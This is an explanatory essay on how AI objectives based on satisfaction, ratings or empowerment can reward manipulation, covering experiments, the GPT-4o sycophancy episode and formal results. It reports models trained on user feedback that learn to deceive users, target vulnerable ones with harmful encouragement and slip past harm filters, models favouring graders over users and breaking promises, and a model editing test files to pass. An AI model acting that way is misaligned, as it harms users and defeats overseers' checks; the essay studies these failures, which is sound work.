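AI systems have changed real people's preferences in several recent experiments, though none shows a system learning to do so for a higher score. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial conducted with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (participants could choose both). Willingness to choose an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people randomly assigned to discuss personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones, so familiarity with the chatbot alone doesn't explain the change.

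This may be ordinary learning. In shorter experiments by the same researchers, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to change one's mind. But participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to choose AI afterwards. A company that measures satisfaction with its chatbot would record a success in either case, even if some users had stopped wanting to confide in their friends. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

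How long these changes last seems to depend on how much exposure people get and whether the system is trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice about other people's dilemmas. Those who first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini afterwards gave more weight to personal interests than those who read fixed AI-written text, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a values questionnaire. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. The models had been instructed not to recommend anything, and their instructions named no values. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that AI made to seek a relationship with users raised users' intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points, but a single exposure had no effect a month later.

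The effects of deliberate persuasion lasted longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to shift 53 people's judgements of immoral acts. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely moved after conversations with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

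A deployed system can also shift opinions without holding a conversation. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in 2023 with 4,965 US users of the social network X. The algorithmic feed, which selects and reorders posts, moved their views on policy and current events to the right. The result doesn't show whether this shift made them easier to please.

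### Content with very little

Circumstances can lower people's wants even when no machine is involved. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to describe people whose wants shrink, without their noticing, to fit what they can get. He distinguished this from the Stoic practice of deliberately training oneself to want less. If the fox lost interest only because it could not reach the grapes, its indifference is a poor reason to keep them out of reach.

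Amartya Sen made a related objection to measuring welfare by satisfied desires. People who have lived with poverty or subordination for years often learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so their deprivation looks smaller than it is. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived. Someone who adapts to an injury by taking up new pursuits may be living well, but a satisfaction score doesn't distinguish this from resignation to deprivation. If a system neglects someone for long enough, their score may recover even though the neglect continues.

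Maximin and the Nash product seem designed to protect such people, but both depend only on satisfaction levels. Suppose an assistant schedules repairs for three tenants, each of whom wants ten. A tenant's satisfaction is the share of the wanted repairs that the assistant has completed. Maya has had eight done, Tom five and Rosa one. This week the assistant has time to finish Tom's five small jobs, do two of Rosa's larger ones, or convince Rosa that eight of her outstanding requests were unreasonable. If convinced, Rosa would want only two repairs, one of which is already done.

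| This week's work | Satisfaction (Maya, Tom, Rosa) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Finish Tom's repairs | 0.8, 1.0, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Do two of Rosa's repairs | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Talk Rosa out of eight requests | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

If the assistant maximises the sum, it goes to Tom's flat, which is hard on Rosa but at least gets something repaired. If it maximises the Nash product or uses maximin, it talks Rosa out of her requests. Both of these objectives favour gains for people who have little, whether the gain comes from repairs or from lower expectations. In this example, favouring the worst-off means that manipulating Rosa raises the score more than manipulating anyone else.

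As with the assistant's hour, if Rosa could be made fully content with what she has, all three rules, including the sum, would recommend doing so. Changing the measure works better here than changing the rule. If the assistant counted completed repairs instead of satisfied wants, persuasion would leave Rosa at 1, and both the Nash product and maximin would have the assistant do two of her repairs.

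### Penalties and imagined preferences

The last row of the recommender table shows the effect of a penalty for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained the far-sighted recommender to score well by all three sets of tastes, with equal weight on each. Engagement fell by 30 per cent, but the value measured by users' initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21.

The researchers could do this because they knew their simulated users' tastes. A company sees only clicks and has to estimate the tastes behind them. When the researchers trained the recommender on a model learned from past clicks, the three scores added up to 15.52, almost as high as the 16.05 they reached with full knowledge. The same model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, though it still ranked the two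 recommenders correctly.

Such a penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the system. If the system scores its recommendations by an old model of that user's tastes, it will keep offering too little politics. Estimating how tastes would have developed without the system avoids this in principle, but random recommendations are an unrealistic model of natural development. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* also considers defining preferences as what people would have wanted without the AI's interference, but finds it unclear how to do that.

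The post suggests looking for signs of manipulation instead. Suppose an AI can make someone want either paperclips, for a maximum score of 100, or staples, for a maximum of 90. It turns the person into a paperclip fanatic. If the designer multiplies the staple scores by 1.2, their maximum becomes 108 and the AI turns the person into a staple fanatic. An AI that was only learning what the person wanted would give the same answer both times, so a result that changes with the scale suggests manipulation. But the test fails if the AI turns the person into a yes-man instead, because it would do that whatever the scale.

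### Shorter horizons and consent

No single planning horizon is safe against both slow and immediate forms of influence. A short horizon prevents the conversion of Bob, which isn't worthwhile until the third step, and any other influence that takes longer than the system can plan for. It also rules out useful work that takes as long, such as teaching someone a difficult idea. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement on the first step but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait whenever a user still trusts it, while one that looks further ahead counts the lost engagement and mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

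The remaining option is to ask people whether they agree to the influence. Their answer can depend on when they are asked, since Bob says no before his conversion and yes after it. People also cannot agree to persuasion they don't notice, and Teng's participants apparently didn't notice it. A yes-man's agreement is worthless because he would agree to anything. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about changes in moral judgements. Some are genuine reconsideration, and a designer who wants to follow only those has to know how each change came about.

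This kind of history could help distinguish Diana from Bob, which their scores cannot do. Diana might ask the trainer on an energetic morning to nudge her that evening, but few people would ask a system to make them conspiracy theorists. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to record such a request, because its reward functions rate the system's actions and not the changes in the person. They suggest extending it so that people can rate the changes too. Even then, if Diana tells the trainer in the evening to leave her alone, the trainer has to decide whether the new instruction cancels the old one, just as Alice's assistant does when she asks for fast food.

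## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Companies that run chatbots ask users whether they liked a reply, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but rarely ask what influence users would accept. The clicks are free and can be used directly for training. Unlike the pooled comparisons in standard RLHF, they come from the people talking to the chatbot, which may have a lot of information about them.

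A thumbs-up is a proxy for satisfaction, but a poor one when a user likes a reply that harms them or can't see what the chatbot actually did. Training on the total number of thumbs-ups rewards these replies like any others, and the total doesn't show which users received them.

### What the models learned

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second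 less likely.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, or to put users off booking |
| Advice | A harmful action they were considering and would enjoy | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

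Harmful replies appeared after only a few rounds. The same thing happened with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than "tampering" because the model exploits a flaw in how users rate replies and doesn't make a lasting change to what users want. It is therefore specification gaming, with the ratings as the specification. The traveller whose booking failed still wants a ticket, and gives a high rating because the chatbot lied about the booking.

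The experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people. The booking tool failed every time, for example, and users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the training was the cause.

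### When 2 per cent of users are vulnerable

Many people would give a good rating to honest advice about an addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the rest rated it poorly. The model could read notes about each user, and the notes on gameable users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the vast majority of users properly.

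In one comparison, a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users received the same message with different notes about the user. The message came from a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised him for staying off the drug for three days and challenged the idea that he needed it for work.

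The model didn't need hints about gullibility to target gameable users. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the first group even faster. In a third version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

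Even a few gameable users can make encouragement raise the total rating, if a trait distinguishes them from most other users. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are gameable. They rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9, while everyone else rates honest advice 8 and encouragement 2. Compared with giving everyone honest advice, encouraging everyone would gain 1,000 points and lose 58,800. But suppose 180 of the gameable users have a trait that only 98 of the others share. Encouraging only the users with that trait gains 180 × 5 = 900 points and loses 98 × 6 = 588, so the total rises. If 196 of the others had the trait, the loss would be 1,176 and honest advice for everyone would score higher.

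Whether targeting is optimal depends more on how reliably the model can recognise gameable users than on how many there are. With perfect recognition, targeting would be optimal even if only one user among millions were gameable, although training might never find that strategy.

### What the average records

The figures below assume that 2 in every 100 users are gameable, that the model recognises all of them, and that honest advice is really worth 8 to every user and encouragement 1.

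| Reply to gameable users | Average rating | Lowest rating | Average real value | Lowest real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest advice | 7.92 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Encouragement | 8.02 | 8 | 7.86 | 1 |

The average rating goes up by a tenth of a point. Even a company that could measure the real value of its replies would see the average value drop by less than 2 per cent, which is easy to mistake for noise.

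Maximin applied to the real values would reveal the problem, because the minimum falls from 8 to 1. But a company that applies maximin to the ratings will prefer encouragement, because the lowest rating doubles. The Nash product of the ratings also rises, as both scores did when the assistant talked a tenant out of her repairs.

Standard tests, which also average over many prompts, did no better. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. Models trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference from the original.

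### Safety training and filters

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to stop the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The second remedy was to use another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

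In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this subtler steering, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions described hiding such an error from the user as deception.

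In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The models' reasoning was not much of a safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained model write out private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would have found few.

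### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company had trained partly on users' approval. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. It flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

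The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, including whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the clicks may not fully explain the sycophancy.

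Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial couldn't have settled the question, because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people like flattery, they will give it a thumbs-up both in training and in the trial. A second measurement is a useful check only if its errors differ from those of the first. The testers' impressions were less precise than the trial, but they didn't depend on what users liked.

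Simon Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In that statement, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reports 500 million weekly users and accepts that no single default personality can suit them all. If 2 per cent of those users were gameable, that would be ten million people. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users. The change was obvious to so many people that the company acted within days.

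### When a grader gives the score

In much of today's training, an automated grader scores the model, for example by running tests on code the model has written. The model may then learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what the user wants. This is hard to detect because both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or the users' by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and the other copy's said the reverse. If the first copy then uses more double quotation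 marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. The documents described both preferences because a model told only about the grader's might assume that users shared it.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less across stages when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, so the later models were not just more responsive to documents in general.

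The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
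| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model kept its promise nine times in ten when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only that condition would have concluded that it was the more honest of the two models. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

These results come from one training run, and most of the tests are short programming tasks. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to favour a known party. The method identified that party in most cases, but on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. It may therefore underestimate loyalty to users. That bias can't easily explain a change between stages of the same run, since every stage got the same documents.

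Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The research group Redwood Research trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, and it learned to pass by editing the test files. In a comparison on short tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's shift only from 2 points to 15.

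A chatbot trained on its users' approval is optimised for their satisfaction only as far as the grader rewards it, so anything the grader doesn't check is not part of the objective.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what an optimiser does with something that its objective omits. They make four assumptions:

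- *L* attributes describe the world, and a person's utility rises continuously with each of them.
- The attributes compete. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value *b*ᵢ.
- The system maximises a proxy that rises continuously with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

If the system settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint without changing the proxy. The system could then use that room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the original state would not maximise the proxy.

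Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement quality, may at some point reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total of 20. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. Someone who watched only the early stages, while the total was rising, would have concluded that the proxy worked.

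Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an attribute reaching its minimum isn't always a disaster. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough.

They leave combining several people's preferences to future work, but the proof carries over if each attribute is one person's satisfaction. Suppose a third person also needs help during the assistant's hour, but nobody records their satisfaction. The sum, the Nash product and maximin all divide the hour between the first two people and leave the third with nothing. So does any other formula that rises when both recorded numbers rise, because a minute spent on the third person could be split between the first two to raise both numbers.

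The assumption that satisfactions compete is essential. If the recorded people want a street light, their unrecorded neighbour gets the light as well.

Chatbot ratings leave out everyone who isn't a user. Some users in the therapy conversations were tempted by theft or violence, and their potential victims gave no ratings. When the model encouraged such a user, the harm to the victim didn't lower the model's score.

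### Counted but mismeasured

A gameable user is in a different position, because their rating counts as much as anyone else's but omits part of their own good, such as their health. The theorem then applies within one person. If an optimiser can gain more approval by sacrificing some of the user's health, it will keep doing so for as long as it can.

The two failures need different remedies. A person the objective omits should be given a weight, but giving more weight to a person it mismeasures makes the problem worse. In the example with 10,000 users, suppose a well-meaning designer counts each gameable user's rating ten times. Encouraging the 180 users with the telltale trait then gains 9,000 points instead of 900. This policy would raise the total even if nearly 1,500 of the other users had the same trait and received the same harmful reply.

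An objective can also count everything that matters but trade those things off against each other at the wrong rate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. In its example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but its score can still be highest when it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

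Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome as bad as a given level if and only if some outcome that is Pareto optimal across attributes, rather than agents, is that bad. This result is weaker than the one about omissions because it shows only that a harmful proxy exists, whereas any proxy that ignores a competing attribute will push that attribute to its minimum if the system settles.

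On OpenAI's account, the GPT-4o update looks like a case of bad trade-offs, since the main signal still counted but had less influence. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The flattering reply scores higher overall once thumbs-ups make up more than 40 per cent of the weight. Several small changes that each look harmless can together cross such a threshold.

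The harm a faulty measure does also depends on the pattern of its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a random error. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.) If the errors follow a normal distribution, the problem is mild. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher score tends to mean a worse result among the highest-scoring options. This suggests that a few users whose ratings are badly wrong could do more damage than many whose ratings are slightly off.

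Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to limit the damage. The first is to forbid the system to change anything the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do without a list of what has been left out. The second is to replace the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. They prove that this helps if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond.

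OpenAI's withdrawal of the update was a rough version of the second method, and it depended on people noticing the problem. If only 2 per cent of users had received the harmful replies, a reviewer who read 100 conversations from randomly chosen users would have had a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

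## Counting people's options instead of their satisfaction

Clicks, ratings and satisfied wants all depend partly on a person's state of mind, which a system can change. One proposed remedy is to measure what people could get if they wanted it, instead of whether they have what they want. Suppose Rosa, the tenant whom the assistant talked out of eight repairs, can have any one of nine outstanding repairs done next week by asking for it, which gives her nine options. If the assistant persuades her that eight of the repairs are unreasonable, she still has nine options because she could still ask for any of them, so the assistant gains nothing by making her content. With this objective, the assistant also doesn't have to work out what she wants, which it might get wrong.

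The best-known measure of this kind in AI research is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, whatever the agent's goals are. In symbols, it is

max I(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the agent's next sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state that results. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions. Someone facing four doors that lead to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, because 2² = 4. If all four doors lead to the same room, or if chance alone decides where each one leads, the empowerment is zero.

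### A bystander in the hallway

Researchers had trained assistants to increase one person's empowerment, but mostly in settings with no one else present. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that assists a nurse while sharing the corridors with patients and other staff.

The experiments take place on small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, in some versions after collecting a key. Both can stand on the goal square at once, so they don't compete. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. It estimates the user's empowerment by simulating what would happen if the user moved at random, and it learns to raise that estimate.

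In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which traps the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could pull the box back afterwards. It does neither because its objective doesn't include the bystander's empowerment.

Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do. The table describes one hand-made layout for each version.

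| What the assistant can do | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | It blocked the bystander's hallway |
| Walk around, push boxes only | The user gained less, but the bystander lost about as much |
| Move any box, without being on the grid itself | The bystander still lost empowerment |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more as training went on |

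The results were similar when they replaced empowerment with three simpler measures, such as the number of squares the user could reach.

In a revised version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested 400 generated layouts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the set-up. These figures don't estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, because the program that generates the layouts traps the user with boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route. The user therefore starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose.

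For comparison, they trained an assistant to maximise the user's chance of reaching a particular goal. It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more than the assistant that maximised empowerment. The rules of the grid may explain the difference. People can't walk through one another, so a bystander on the user's route causes a delay, which an assistant that knows the route can prevent by freezing the bystander somewhere else. Empowerment depends on all the squares the user might reach, and one person standing in the way usually rules out only a few of them. Freezing that person therefore gains less, except near a bottleneck.

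So the bystander got some protection when the assistant didn't know the user's goal, but only by accident, because neither assistant gave the bystander's interests any weight. The bystander was in the same position as the unrecorded third person in the example of the assistant's hour.

An assistant could take more in a larger world than in a hallway. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) extends empowerment beyond small grids by counting the skills an agent could carry out from its current position. Maximising their own empowerment leads the paper's agents to gather resources and, in the game Crafter, to build a house. An assistant that gathered resources for one user could leave less for everyone else.

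### Adding the bystander to the score

The obvious fix is to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. To test this, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from blocking the way with a box.

In those 106 layouts, an assistant trained on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than before, but the user earned less. Whether that is a fault depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, as acknowledged in the revised paper. In one layout shown in detail in the paper, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

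Because bits are logarithms, maximising this sum is the same as maximising a Nash product of the two people's effective numbers of options. But it gives weaker protection than a Nash product of satisfactions, because a person with no influence still has one option, which is whatever happens anyway, so their factor in the product is 1 rather than 0.

Suppose an assistant can give the user 64 options and the bystander 1, or the user 8 and the bystander 4. The first outcome scores 6 + 0 = 6 bits and the second scores 3 + 2 = 5. Maximising the sum of their empowerment therefore leaves the bystander with no choice.

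### Influence over things nobody wants

Empowerment also counts influence over trivial things. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose to give someone control over irrelevant details instead of controls that let them attain every goal they might have. For example, a lamp with 1,024 light patterns gives its owner 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel with four buttons, for heating, food, a phone call and opening the door, gives only 2.

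Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the controls do what people expect. If someone rewires the panel so that each button has the effect written on another button's label, the four buttons still have four different effects, and the empowerment is still 2 bits. But a person who trusts the labels gets the wrong thing every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a related measure, how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. They conclude that only a measure of whether people would attain their goals can provide a guarantee.

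The choice of measure matters in ordinary cases too. In simulations of random environments, the measures tested were correlated, but they ranked the same state best only about half the time.

### A score for human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that is based on goals and covers any number of people. The AI system, which they call a robot, has a model of the world and of how people behave, and a list of goals that people might have, such as being on a particular square. It never tries to find out which of these goals anyone has.

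For each person and each goal *g* on the list, the robot estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would attain *g* if they were pursuing it. The estimate accounts for people's mistakes, other people's behaviour and the robot's own future actions. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no utility monster can dominate the score by caring enormously about one goal.

The robot then combines a person's probabilities into an effective number of options, *X*, and converts it to bits:

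*X* = Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ, and power = log₂ *X*.

If someone can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty, *X* is *k*. The exponent ζ is above 1, so unreliable options count for less, and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With that value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 2, or 1 bit. If the person can choose only between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes, each outcome is attainable with probability ½, so *X* = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

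The robot's score is the sum of −*X*^(−ξ) over everyone, where ξ controls how strongly the score favours people with little power. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1, so each person contributes −1/*X*. This is the alpha-fair curve at α = 2, applied to options instead of satisfaction. In the example above, the outcome with 64 options and 1 option scores about −1.02, while the one with 8 and 4 scores about −0.38. The robot therefore chooses the more equal outcome, unlike an assistant that maximises the sum of bits.

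Two further steps turn this into behaviour:

- The robot adds up the scores over time, giving less weight to the distant future. Before adding, it raises the size of each moment's total to a power slightly above 1, so that a period of severe powerlessness counts for more than the same loss spread out.
- It favours better actions without always taking the best one. In the experiment described below, an action with twice the expected cost of another is 32 times less likely. This is a precaution in case the score omits some aspect of power.

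One attractive feature of the objective is that it gives the robot a reason to explain itself and keep its word, even when it doesn't know what the person wants. Suppose the robot can do either of two tasks, and a person has two buttons but doesn't know what they do. The person has to guess, so whichever task they want gets done half the time, and *X* is 2 × (½)² = ½. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who never makes mistakes always gets the task they want, and *X* rises to 2.

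### Taking away someone's last choice

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two things. The calculation is short:

1. A person with two options contributes −½, and a person with one option contributes −1. Taking away the last choice therefore lowers the score by ½.
2. Another person who already has at least two options contributes −½ or more. However many options they gain, their contribution stays below zero, so it rises by less than ½.
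3. The total therefore falls, however much the other person gains.

This guarantee covers only one other person. In a later paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the same curve from axioms and state the limit exactly. If everyone starts with two options, no gain to *k* other people can make up for the loss as long as

*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

At ξ = 1, this gives *k* = 1. If two other people each go from two options to four, their contributions rise by ¼ each, which cancels the loss. Any further gain makes the exchange worthwhile. With a thousand others, each needs to go from 2 options to only slightly more than 2.002.

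Protecting one person's last choice against a thousand others would take a ξ of about 10, and against eight billion, about 33. With ξ at 33, one more option for one person counts about 17 billion times as much as one more for someone with twice as many. The rule is then maximin in practice, with the same drawbacks. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme even without such a high setting, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

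The guarantee also fails if the other person starts with no choice. Suppose Ann has two options and Bob has one, which gives a score of −1.5. Leaving Ann with one option and giving Bob three raises the score to about −1.33, so the robot would leave Ann with no choice. That is easier to defend than doing so to benefit someone who already has many options, but Ann might have thought the objective ruled it out.

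The objective also doesn't ensure that everyone gets a choice. In an example from the 2025 paper's supplement, the robot divides one unit of a resource between two people, and a share *m* gives a person *m*² bits of power. Giving everything to one person leaves that person with two options and the other with one, for a score of −1.5. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, or about 1.19 options, for a lower score of −1.68. Although the rule strongly favours equality, the robot gives one person everything because small amounts of the resource are nearly useless. If power rises in proportion to the resource, or with diminishing returns, the robot splits the resource equally.

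### A test with one person

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world with a robot and one simulated human. A locked door blocked the human's way. The human wanted to reach a particular square, but the robot didn't know that and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This shows that the robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without knowing anyone's goal. It does not test aggregation across people, because there is only one person and the robot never has to choose between one person's options and another's. A robot maximising ordinary empowerment might well have opened the door too.

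The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. Layouts like Yang's would be a natural first test, because a robot with this objective would have to count the bystander's options as well as the user's.

### Higher scores without more choice

The preference for reliable outcomes lets the robot raise the score without giving anyone a choice. Suppose a canteen serves one of eight meals at random, and a person might want any of them. Each possible goal has a one-in-eight chance, so *X* is 8 × (⅛)² = ⅛, and the person contributes −8 to the score. If the robot makes the canteen serve porridge every day, one goal is certain and the others are impossible, so *X* rises to 1 and the contribution rises to −1. Offering a real choice between two meals would raise the contribution only slightly more, to −½.

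Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from removing the variety. Some people would like a predictable canteen because they could plan around it, but they would have no more say over lunch than before.

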